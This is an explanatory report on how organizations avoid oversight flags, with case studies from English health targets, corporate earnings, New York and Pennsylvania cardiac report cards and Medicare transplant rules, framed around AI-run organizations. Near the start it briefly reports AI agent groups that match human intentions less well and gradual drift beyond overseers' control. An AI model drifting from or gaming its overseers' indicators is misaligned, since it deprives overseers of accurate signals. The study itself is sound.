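# How honest organizations change their conduct to avoid oversight flags, and what this means for AI-run organizations

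## How a warning indicator can change the conduct of an honest organization

Regulators, lenders, investors and the public cannot watch everything an organization does, so they watch a few numbers, such as a hospital's death rate, a company's ratio of debt to earnings or a nuclear plant's count of emergency shutdowns. These numbers are easy to follow, and a bad value suggests that something may be wrong. Organizations know which numbers their overseers watch and adjust to them. Often they make the change the overseer wanted, such as more careful surgery. But an organization with nothing wrong may also give up useful work because it could worsen the number, and patients or customers then lose the benefit.

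An *indicator* is a measured quantity that an overseer watches for signs of trouble. A *threshold* is the value beyond which the overseer flags an organization, and a *flag* is the official or public signal and any review or penalty that follows. A *false positive* is a flag on an organization that has nothing wrong with it. False positives arise because few indicators measure the trouble itself. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, borrows a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that a bad value is a reason to look inside, where an inspector may find nothing wrong. *Flag avoidance* is any change in conduct or reports that an organization makes to escape a flag.

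By 2005 English general practitioners had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. Suppose a patient who feels well wants a routine check in nine days' time, when she is off work. If the measure counts those nine days as a wait, she makes the practice look slow, and enough patients like her would get it flagged even if it keeps nobody waiting. The practice can avoid this by refusing to book more than two days ahead. Bevan and Hood report that during the 2005 election campaign a voter complained to Prime Minister Tony Blair that, because of the target, many local health bodies would not book any appointment more than 48 hours in advance. One voter's complaint is thin evidence of how many did so, but the incentive is clear. Refusing advance bookings improves the waiting figures but prevents patients from booking a later date that suits them.

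The same terms apply to an *AI-run organization*, one in which AI systems do most of the work and make many of the decisions. Such organizations are few and new. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, described three businesses that an AI system runs for its builder, Skyfall AI. One had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, and another was still 3% below its level at purchase. According to Skyfall AI, a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Researchers differ on what counts as an AI-run organization. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) uses the term "autonomous business model" for a firm whose algorithms carry out and adapt the business without constant human direction. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concerns groups of AI agents that work together. With some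 underlying models, but not all, the groups matched human intentions less well than single agents did. Agents at AI companies may soon approve steps as consequential as a costly training run, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), from the safety group Apollo Research.

One worry about such organizations is *drift*, in which an organization gradually departs from what the people responsible for it want. Nobody has to intend it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. If every step looks sensible, no single step can alert an overseer, who then has to rely on indirect signs that healthy organizations sometimes show too.

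### Avoidance and concealment

Some organizations keep their numbers clean to hide real trouble, while an honest one has no such trouble and only wants to avoid spending a year proving it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether an overseer who could see everything would still raise the flag. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and he appeared able to stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion. A fully informed overseer would have flagged him at once, but would have left alone the practice with the nine-day booking.

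Bevan and Hood sort health providers by motive into four groups. "Saints" report their own failings. "Honest triers" neither advertise their failures nor misrepresent the data. "Reactive gamers" share the overseer's goals but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" like Shipman reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. The organizations that stopped booking ahead count as reactive gamers. They would still pass the test of the all-seeing overseer, since they wanted patients treated and were treating them, so this report needs a broader definition of "honest" than Bevan and Hood's.

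Organizations also change groups. Bevan and Hood expect saints and honest triers to start gaming once they learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage. They could not measure how far this had gone in England, because nobody had systematically audited the reported figures. The partial studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the units examined.

An organization that tries to avoid flags can change its work or only its records. *Real distortion* changes what the organization does, as when it refuses a patient or cancels an investment. *Reporting distortion* changes only how its staff record or classify what they do, and in extreme cases it becomes fraud. Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, uses the word "creative" only for reporting that uses discretion the rules allow, and treats fraud as a separate danger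 that grows where outside audit is weak. In practice, creative reporting and fraud are hard to tell apart. When Britain's National Audit Office examined hospital waiting lists in 2001, it found improper adjustments at nine health service trusts. Some were made by junior staff following established but incorrect procedures, and others looked like deliberate misstatement.

Auditors can check records more easily than business judgment, which gives honest managers a reason to distort their business decisions rather than their accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, and interviewed 20, about the earnings figures that investors watch. They asked what a company might do if its quarterly earnings looked likely to fall short. Some 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising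 or maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9% would alter an accounting assumption. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but cannot readily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and Graham and colleagues concede that managers may be more willing to admit to business decisions than to accounting changes. Still, 15 of the 20 interviewees did not see such steps as cheating, and thought that every company would or should take them, provided that it kept within the accounting rules and did not sacrifice too much.

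### The forms avoidance takes

The simplest way for an honest organization to avoid being flagged is to refuse hard cases. Surgeons may turn away the sickest patients if the state publishes their death rates, and doctors who fear being wrongly found liable for malpractice have the same reason to do so.

An organization can take a case but delay it, so that it falls outside the period or category the overseer counts. Some English emergency departments, which had to see patients within four hours, made arrivals wait outside in ambulances until the staff were confident of meeting the limit. Bevan and Hood report a parliamentary committee's finding that a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that figure is probably too low.

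Relabelling changes what a case is called without changing the case itself. English hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Ambulance services had to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Investigators found that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to fall under the limit, which left a spike at eight minutes where the counts should have tailed off smoothly. Some services logged fewer than 10% of their calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50%. Relabelling sometimes affected care too, since some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases labelled life-threatening.

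Keeping a margin means staying well inside the threshold in case of bad luck. A company that expects to meet its earnings target exactly may turn down a good project because an unforeseen expense could arise before the quarter ends. Several ambulance services did the opposite, aiming to meet their 75% target but not exceed it. This is probably because they had more control over their results, and an organization that can control its number closely doesn't need a margin.

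Finally, an organization can avoid crossing a threshold by not collecting the number at all. Graham and colleagues found something similar in corporate disclosure, where executives withhold voluntary figures partly because publishing once sets a precedent that is hard to maintain. When an organization doesn't measure something, overseers lose information, and the organization loses information it could have used itself. Overseers can also be tempted not to look. Bevan and Hood suspect that British ministers ignored gaming because examining it closely might have undermined the successes they had reported.

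### The decision rule

Suppose a useful action is worth V to everyone it affects, the organization included, and that the organization's own share of the gain is v. The action raises the chance of a flag by d, and a flag would cost the organization C. The organization forgoes the action when

d × C > v

and the public loses V. This loss is the *forgone value*. In the table below V is always $2 million.

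| What changes | v | d (percentage points) | C | d × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.5m | 1.0 | $100m | $1.0m | Dropped |
| Smaller effect on the flag | $0.5m | 0.4 | $100m | $0.4m | Goes ahead |
| Organization captures more of the value | $1.2m | 1.0 | $100m | $1.0m | Goes ahead |
| Flag costs less | $0.5m | 1.0 | $40m | $0.4m | Goes ahead |

The break-even point is d = v / C, or 0.5 percentage points with the starting figures. For the public, the action would be worth taking at any d below 2 percentage points, because V / C is 2%, even if the whole $100 million were a loss to society and not just business that passes to a competitor. Between 0.5 and 2 points, an honest organization that calculates correctly therefore drops an action that would benefit the public as a whole.

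An earlier formal version of this rule comes from the economics of law. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* shows that a person goes ahead with a harmless act only if its private benefit exceeds the chance that an authority examines the act, multiplied by the chance that the examination ends in a mistaken penalty and by the size of that penalty. If an overseer examines one case in ten and wrongly penalizes one in ten of the harmless ones it examines, d is 1 percentage point. If the error rate drops to 4 in 100, d falls to 0.4 points and the action goes ahead again. Kaplow's harmless act benefits only the person who does it, so v and V are equal in his model. When other people share the benefit, the loss from deterring the act is larger. Kaplow asks how much proof to require, given that an easier standard deters more offenders but also more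 innocent people.

With a running indicator, d also depends on how close the organization is to the threshold, so an action that hardly matters far below it can matter a great deal just beneath it. Graham and colleagues tested something close to this. They described a project with a 16% return, at a company whose capital costs 12%, that would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and asked how likely the company was to go ahead. The average answer was 80% when the project would leave earnings exactly at the analysts' forecast, and 59% when it would leave them ten cents below.

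The rule fits the answers so far, but it also implies that a company already certain to miss should go back to taking good projects, since another ten-cent drop cannot cause a flag that is coming anyway. The answers did not recover in that case. The average for a company already 50 cents short was 52%, which surprised Graham and colleagues. Perhaps investors punish a large miss more than a small one, so that C grows with the size of the miss and the rule still holds in a modified form. The question was hypothetical, and only about a tenth of the executives approached replied, so the survey is better evidence of executives' willingness to give up good projects than of how much good investment companies actually gave up.

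C may be much larger than any official penalty. Investors assume that a sound company can always find a spare cent or two, so they read a narrow miss as a sign of deeper trouble. One finance chief compared it to seeing a single cockroach and inferring hundreds behind the walls. Managers also bear some of the cost personally. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," another executive said. A manager who bears much of the cost of a flag but gets little of the gain from an action will drop actions that the organization as a whole would have kept.

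### Why a fall in activity does not prove distortion

Suppose an overseer starts publishing an indicator, and the activity it covers then falls. For example, hospitals perform fewer operations or companies start fewer projects. The decision rule would cause such a fall, but so would several other things.

The activity that stopped may have been bad. If surgeons had been operating on people who stood to gain nothing, V was zero or negative, and the indicator worked as intended. Clients may also have left by choice. Patients who read the published figures can choose another hospital, and then the first hospital has refused nobody. Work may have moved to another provider, in which case the loss is V minus the value the new provider delivers. If one hospital turns down an operation worth $2 million and another performs it at a value of $1.8 million, the public has lost $0.2 million. If the second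 hospital does it better, the public has gained. Opportunities may also have shrunk for unrelated reasons. Graham and colleagues note that a cut to a research budget can look like an attempt to protect earnings but may only mean that the company had fewer projects worth funding.

Each of these needs different evidence. A count across all providers shows whether work disappeared or moved. Following the people an organization turned away shows whether they were worse off, which is the most direct evidence of forgone value and usually the hardest to get. A comparison with places that had no indicator helps to rule out general trends. In England, which published ratings of its hospital trusts, records for the end of March 2003 showed almost no patients who had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. The figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not publish such ratings,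 were 10, 16 and 22 percent. The difference makes a UK-wide cause unlikely, but it does not rule out distorted reporting, because the English trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them.

A second source of measurement can show how much of a reported improvement is real. Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of English emergency patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported being seen in that time. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so by patients' accounts waits did get shorter, though hospitals still fell well short of the performance they reported.

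## Heart-surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the patient's body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. In the late 1980s New York's health commissioner noticed that patients' death rates varied widely between hospitals. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the state gave the New York Times the first results in 1990 with the hospitals numbered but not named, and the names came out the next day. After a lawsuit under freedom of information law, the state released figures for individual surgeons too.

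New York began regularly publishing hospital figures in December 1990 and surgeon figures in 1992, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Researchers call these reports report cards. At the time, no other state had compulsory public reports that used clinical detail beyond ordinary hospital discharge records.

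### How the states adjusted the figures

A surgeon who takes very ill patients will lose more of them, however good the surgery. *Risk adjustment* corrects an indicator for the difficulty of the cases an organization takes on. For bypass surgery, statisticians use the records of past patients to estimate each new patient's chance of dying, given age, earlier heart operations, other diseases and so on. The sum of those chances is the number of deaths to expect, and then

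adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose 3% of bypass patients die statewide, and a surgeon operates on 100 people so ill that the model predicts 4 deaths. If 4 die, the raw rate is 4%, but the adjusted rate is 3%, the same as the state's. A fifth death raises the adjusted rate to 3.75%. New York also flagged hospitals and surgeons whose adjusted rates were statistical outliers.

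A surgeon who examines a patient can see differences in severity that the model misses. If two patients have diabetes on their records, the model gives both the same chance of dying, even if one has a far more severe case. A surgeon who accepts the sicker patient takes on extra risk that her rating isn't adjusted for. Dranove and colleagues point out that surgeons would have reason to refuse very ill patients even if the model were right on average. Results for these patients vary more, and a surgeon loses more from a run of bad luck that puts her at the bottom of a published list than she gains from an equal run of good luck. Weak surgeons have an extra reason to refuse them. The gap between weak and strong surgeons is probably widest on the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon can look almost as good as a strong one by treating healthier patients.

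In the decision rule, d (the extra chance of a flag) is largest for surgeons who operate least, because one death raises the raw death rate by a percentage point for a surgeon with 100 patients but by only a tenth of a point for a surgeon with 1,000.

### Who got surgery and what became of them

Most earlier research had looked only at patients who had the operation, which can make a harmful change look like an improvement. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who need a bypass, 900 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 100 have a 20% risk, but the state's records do not distinguish the two groups. If surgeons operate on everyone, 38 people die and the published rate is 3.8%. If surgeons instead refuse half of the high-risk group, and 36% of those refused die without the operation, surgeons lose 28 of their 950 patients and the published rate falls to 2.9%. Another 18 people die without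 surgery, so total deaths rise from 38 to 46.

Dranove and colleagues avoided the problem by studying everyone who had a particular illness, a heart attack. They used national claims records for 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, covering about 1.77 million patients with a new heart attack and about 970,000 bypass patients. People with a heart attack go to a hospital whether or not any surgeon wants them, so the report cards should not have changed who was in the heart-attack group. Many of these patients were candidates for a bypass, and in 1994, 16% had one within a year. For each outcome, the researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in the other states. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before, which nobody could alter afterwards to improve a surgeon's figures.

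Data on bypass and heart-attack patients can distinguish two possible effects of report cards. If surgeons were refusing sick patients, the average bypass patient would become healthier while the average heart-attack patient did not. If the report cards were helping patients find suitable hospitals, each hospital's heart-attack patients would become more alike, and the sickest would increasingly go to the strongest hospitals.

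Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, that spending fell by 7 percent for the average bypass patient in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511 after inflation, and barely changed in the rest of the country. For heart-attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9 percent both in the two states and elsewhere. With controls for hospital type, state and year, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, and heart-attack patients did not. Heart-attack patients within each hospital also became more alike. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals, which they used as a stand-in for high quality, were as ill as before. The whole decline came from the other hospitals, whose bypass patients became 11 to 19 percent less ill.

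The next table gives the effects on heart-attack patients in the year after admission, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in a hospital during the year before admission. The ranges come from assuming that New York's reports began to matter in either 1991 or 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
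| Had a bypass | up 0.8 to 1.4 | about unchanged |
| Had an angioplasty (opening the artery with a balloon) | down 1.0 to 1.7, not statistically significant | down 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | down 0.2 | up 2.1 |
| Had another heart attack | down 0.1 to 0.2, not statistically significant | up 0.4 |
| Died | up 0.1 to 0.4, not statistically significant | up 0.4 to 0.8, significant only with the 1993 date |
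| Hospital spending | up about 3% | up 5 to 6% |

For scale, about 9% of all heart-attack patients in 1994 returned with heart failure within a year, and a third died. Treatment also slowed. The chance of a catheterization (a test in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries) within a day of admission fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues suggest this happened because choosing and redirecting patients takes time.

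The harm to sicker patients looks large relative to the treatment they lost. About two more of every 100 came back with heart failure, but fewer than two had lost an angioplasty, so the missing angioplasties could not explain the whole increase even if every one had led to a readmission. Dranove and colleagues believe the rest came from delay and a general caution about invasive treatment, which claims records capture poorly. When they compared the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, sicker patients lost about one bypass and two angioplasties per 100, and about 1.5 more per 100 returned with heart failure. That result is easier to believe, though it still implies that the lost procedures mattered a great deal. In that comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients still was. The harm also held up in a check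 for trends that had begun before the report cards.

Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients and society worse off, "at least in the short run". Their data cover at most the first four years. Later, the weakest surgeons might stop doing bypasses and others might improve, and those gains could outweigh the early losses. The result also comes from only two states, so it holds only if nothing else changed heart care there in the same years.

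### What doctors said they did

Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices*, surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995. In the survey, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists, who send patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients who needed a bypass. The cardiologists' answer is more persuasive because the guide did not rate them and they were describing other people's conduct. However, both groups disliked the guide, and 79% of those who knew of it complained of inadequate risk adjustment, which may have made them readier to report harm.

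*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack et al., 1999) anonymously surveyed all 150 heart surgeons in New York, and 104 replied. Of these, 62% had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, primarily because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed. At least 32% must have given both answers, so many surgeons apparently did not count an occasional refusal as a change in practice. Refusals were more common among surgeons with fewer than 100 cases a year, as the decision rule would predict. Surgeons also left more high-risk bypass patients than torn-aorta patients without an operation, and the state did not publish results for torn aortas.

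These answers are compatible with the smaller change in the Medicare records, where Dranove and colleagues found that patients became only 4 to 5 percent less ill. Most surgeons would need to refuse only one or two patients a year to produce roughly that change, because a small number of very ill people account for most of the earlier hospital spending. For example, suppose the average patient's hospital care had cost $4,850 in the previous year. If surgeons turned away one patient in every 100, whose care had cost $20,000, the average for the rest would fall by about 3 percent. We cannot tell from the surveys whether the refused patients would have benefited from surgery.

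Burack and colleagues also found signs that reporting was distorted. In 58% of cases, the surgeon or an employee supplied the data the state used to judge that surgeon. When asked what most needed improvement, 40% of respondents named gaming with risk factors, meaning that surgeons record patients as sicker than they are so that the model predicts more deaths. Some errors were probably honest mistakes, since 45% chose the wrong definition of a lung disease.

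It is less clear that anyone used the published figures to choose a surgeon. In Schneider and Epstein's survey, 87% of cardiologists said the guide had little or no influence on their referrals. Two decades after New York began publishing, only 25% of 317 cardiologists there reported a moderate or substantial influence, according to Newswise's *Study Shows Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards Do Not Influence Referrals*. But Dranove and colleagues found that sicker patients moved toward teaching hospitals. Cardiologists may understate how much the figures influence them. Or ordinary hospitals may have refused those patients and teaching hospitals may have taken them, in which case some of the improved matching is a result of refusals.

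### The evidence in favour of the report cards

New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Pennsylvania's fell by 26% over four years, according to a state spokesman quoted in *Make cardio stats work for, not against you* (1997). Part of this decline happened everywhere as surgery improved, so it is fairer to compare New York with other states. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that among Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationally. But in Cleveland, where hospitals' results were also public, death rates fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio, according to one of the studies reviewed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016).

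Peterson and colleagues also looked for evidence that high-risk patients were being refused surgery and found none. Older heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass, and the share of New Yorkers who went out of state for one fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Patients' recorded risk before surgery rose, whereas refusals should have lowered it.

Dranove and colleagues also found more bypasses after heart attacks, but only among healthier patients. When they restricted their data to bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. They attribute the fall to a healthier mix of patients, not to better surgery. The findings conflict on whether New York's bypass patients were becoming sicker or healthier, and timing may explain part of the conflict. Peterson's data end in 1992, when the surgeon figures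 had only just appeared. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that hospital and surgeon figures create different incentives. A hospital can improve its score by giving the hardest cases to its best surgeon, while a surgeon with a personal score may prefer not to take them. Consistent with this, Dranove and colleagues estimate a larger shift toward healthier patients when they assume that New York's reports took effect in 1993.

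Omoigui and colleagues (1996) found signs that high-risk patients did leave New York. They reviewed 9,442 bypass operations performed at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio from 1989 to 1993. Of the 482 patients from New York, 44% had already had open-heart surgery and 5.2% died, compared with 21.5% and 2.9% of the Ohio patients. These differences had not been apparent among the clinic's American patients between 1980 and 1988. The clinic's records cover only the people who reached it, however. Fewer New Yorkers could have left the state overall even as those who went to Cleveland became sicker, so Peterson and Omoigui may both be right. Patients who did travel still had their operations, but only after a trip and a delay.

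There is also some evidence of the long-run gain that Dranove and colleagues could not measure. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* reports that, in a later New York study, surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to stop performing the surgery. If those surgeons were worse, their departure saved lives. Epstein, who co-wrote both that study and the Pennsylvania survey, warned that the consequences could be very unfortunate if the ratings identified the wrong surgeons.

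Britain also publishes death rates for named heart surgeons, a practice that grew out of an inquiry into children's deaths at a hospital in Bristol. The evidence on public reporting, however, comes mainly from North America, according to *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019). The reviews cited there suggest that public reporting mostly improves outcomes and may reduce deaths, but the underlying studies disagree so much that Kelham and colleagues hesitate to interpret the average.

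To settle the question, researchers would need data on everyone with the illness, a comparison with places that had no report cards, a measure of severity that doctors cannot influence, and many years of records. Dranove's study meets all of these conditions except the last. Peterson's meets some of them, but its finding on deaths covers only patients who had the operation. The cleanest test would be for a state to publish figures for a randomly chosen group of hospitals and not for the rest. The next best test is to study a change in what a state publishes, such as the one New York made in 2006.

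### Angioplasty and the patients New York stopped counting

In angioplasty, a cardiologist treats the same blocked arteries without open surgery by threading a thin tube to the blockage and widening the artery with a balloon. New York began publishing death rates for the procedure in the 1990s. Massachusetts and other states also adopted some form of public reporting on heart care (*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, 2019). Robeznieks (2005) reported that almost 80% of the New York angioplasty specialists who answered a survey agreed that the published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

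The dispute centred on *cardiogenic shock*, in which a heart attack damages the heart so badly that it can no longer pump enough blood. Many of these patients die whatever doctors do, but reopening the artery quickly improves their chances, and treatment guidelines recommend it. Treating them is therefore very beneficial but also very risky for a cardiologist's published record. Patients in shock have been less likely to get an angioplasty in states with public reporting than in states without it.

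From 2006, New York left heart-attack patients in shock out of its published angioplasty figures. McCabe, a cardiologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues studied 45,977 such patients, a quarter of them in New York, before and after the change. The rest were in four states that had either no such exclusion or no reporting requirement, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment for differences between patients, angioplasty became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). Deaths among New York's shock patients fell by 24%, OR Manager (2016) reported.

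On these figures, about two-thirds of New York's increase came from the exclusion, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparison states. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016), which dates the exclusion to 2008, matched patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan. The share of New York's shock patients who got an angioplasty rose from 31.1% in 2002–2005 to 40.7% from 2008 on, while Michigan's rose from 41.2% to 57.8% (results published by Healio, 2016). Both studies found that New York's rate went up by roughly 30%. But Michigan's went up by 40%, and the gap between the states widened from 10 percentage points to 17, so the comparison with Michigan shows no sign that the exclusion helped.

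The fall in deaths may also reflect a change in which patients were diagnosed with shock. Once that diagnosis takes a patient out of the published figures, doctors have a reason to record it in milder cases. These patients are easier to treat and more likely to survive, so relabelling alone could raise the angioplasty rate and lower the death rate among patients with the diagnosis. McCabe's adjustment for patient differences would remove some of this effect, but only as far as the records show how ill patients were.

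Even after New York excluded shock patients from its published figures, they got fewer angioplasties than shock patients in the comparison states. McCabe and colleagues took this as a possible sign of continued risk aversion, according to Cardiovascular Business. A cardiologist who must decide within minutes may not know whether a patient will meet the official definition of shock, and will still be wary of borderline patients. In 2010 New York also excluded selected patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Strom, McCabe, Waldo and colleagues (2017) set out to evaluate that change in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*. A drawback of each exclusion is that a hospital that treats excluded patients badly no longer looks worse in the published figures.

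The angioplasty death rate has become a less reliable sign of poor care. In the 1990s, most patients who died after the procedure seemed to have suffered a complication of it, so deaths were a reasonable measure of skill. More recent reviews of individual deaths have traced most of them to how ill the patients already were, according to *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024). As fewer deaths come from mistakes, a larger share of flags is likely to be false positives unless the adjustment for severity is very good.

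Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, call risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence of publishing surgical results. They credit the shock exclusion with reducing it but believe that some high-risk groups may still be undertreated. They add that senior surgeons may keep trainees away from difficult operations, an effect that would not appear in the Medicare records. Their narrative review does not formally grade the evidence, so it is a better guide to how the profession now sees the question than to the size of the effect.

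Dranove and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which was to publish results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart-attack patient would still have that patient in its figures, so it would gain nothing from the refusal if surgery was the patient's best chance. Wisconsin began reporting deaths this way in 1991 and California in 1994. In those states, Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of the changes in bypass surgery that they had found in New York and Pennsylvania, and heart failure after a heart attack became slightly less common. This is weak support for the remedy, because both states relied on ordinary discharge records and doctors may have paid the reports little attention.

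## Organ transplant programs flagged by Medicare, 2007 to 2019

A heart surgeon with a bad report card could lose patients and reputation, but a transplant program with bad enough results under Medicare's rule could have to close. (A program is one hospital's work with one organ, so a hospital that transplants both lungs and kidneys has two.) From June 2007 until November 2019, Medicare counted how many of each program's patients died or lost the new organ within a year. Medicare, the main insurer for kidney transplants, could stop paying programs whose count was far above the number predicted from their patients' condition.

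Oversight before 2007 was milder. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) describes the older conditions for kidney centers, which covered matters such as governance, patients' rights and medical records, and set minimum rates of use. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, a public-private body that allocates donated organs, also tracked survival. But *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024) reports that the network had only twice recommended that the government withdraw a center's certification. Medicare wanted a stricter system, in which poor results could lead to a center's termination from Medicare.

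### The rule and one program's position

Using the same kind of risk adjustment as New York's report cards, a national registry calculates the expected number of failures (deaths or lost organs within a year), E. The actual number is O. Medicare flagged a program if all of these held:

- O was more than 3 above E.
- O was more than 1.5 times E.
- The one-sided p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a program performing exactly as expected would have less than a 5% chance of so many failures.

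Each evaluation covered 2.5 years of transplants, and a new window opened every six months, so every transplant counted in five windows.

A program received a lesser deficiency for one bad report. A second within five consecutive reports put its Medicare funding at risk, and it had 210 days to appeal, improve or close. Kasiske, Salkowski and colleagues (2016) report in *Potential Implications of Recent and Proposed Changes in the Regulatory Oversight* that, of the 145 programs that completed this period between 2007 and 2015, Medicare accepted mitigating factors for 55, required 45 to sign an improvement agreement, found 28 back in compliance and terminated 17. Closure was therefore fairly rare even after repeated flags, but C, the cost of a flag in the decision rule, was still high because private insurers could consult the same reports when choosing programs for their patients, and most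 lung programs could hardly survive without public money.

The lung program at Houston Methodist Hospital shows how the conditions interact. In *Characterizing Rational Transplant Program Response to Outcome-Based Regulation*, Mildebrath, Lee and colleagues reconstructed its figures on three dates in 2016. On 18 July, the patients it had transplanted so far in the oldest open window had 17.0 expected deaths. The deaths that had already happened, plus those forecast for patients still in their first year, came to 20.9, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The excess of 3.9 was above 3, but the ratio was only 1.23. With 17.0 expected deaths, the limit set by the ratio is 25.5, so the 26th death would have brought a flag. The program was closer to a flag in the middle window, with 8.1 deaths expected and 10.9 forecast, a ratio of 1.35. The 14th death in that window would have brought a flag.

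Suppose the program then considers a patient whose chance of dying within a year is 8% by the registry's estimate and 15% by the program's own. Accepting her adds 0.15 to the deaths the program should expect but only 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 to the deaths allowed under the ratio, in each of the five open windows. Accepting a second patient, whose chance is 10% by the registry's estimate and 9% by the program's, adds only 0.09 to the deaths it should expect and 0.15 to the deaths allowed. On average, accepting him improves the program's position, so it has a reason to prefer him regardless of which patient needs a lung more.

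### How often the rule flagged good programs

Deaths vary by chance, so a sound program will sometimes have more deaths than expected. Massie and Segev (2013), in *Rates of False Flagging Due to Statistical Artifact in CMS Evaluations*, simulated transplant centers and applied Medicare's method to them over nine overlapping windows, or four and a half years of evaluations. In one simulation every center had the same underlying risk, so every flag was a false positive. The method flagged 10.2% of centers at least once, with rates of 2.5% for low-volume centers and 16.2% for high-volume ones.

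In another simulation, 5% of the centers had twice the normal risk. The rule caught 32% of these, and only 44% of the centers it flagged were poor ones. Out of 1,000 centers, it would catch 16 of the 50 poor ones and also flag about 20 adequate ones. Those 20 are about 2% of the adequate centers, far below 10.2%, so these percentages probably describe a shorter period than the whole four and a half years.

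The table gives the chance of a flag in a single window, calculated from the rule. It assumes that deaths occur independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events). These chances explain both the missed centers and the false positives.

| Expected deaths | Deaths that bring a flag | Condition that decides | Chance of a flag, average program | Chance of a flag, program with twice the expected death rate |
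|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | More than 3 above expected | 0.4% | 5% |
| 6 | 11 | Statistical test | 4.3% | 65% |
| 10 | 16 | Ratio and statistical test | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 | 31 | Ratio | 1.3% | 94% |
| 50 | 76 | Ratio | Under 0.1% | Over 99% |

A tiny program rarely gets a false positive because Medicare flags it only if it has at least four surplus deaths, but for the same reason Medicare almost always misses a dangerous tiny program. Medicare judges very large programs correctly nearly every time. For programs in between, the chance of a false positive approaches 5%, the most that the statistical test allows. Medicare also evaluates each program over a new window every six months, so a program's chance of at least one false positive over several years is higher than the table shows.

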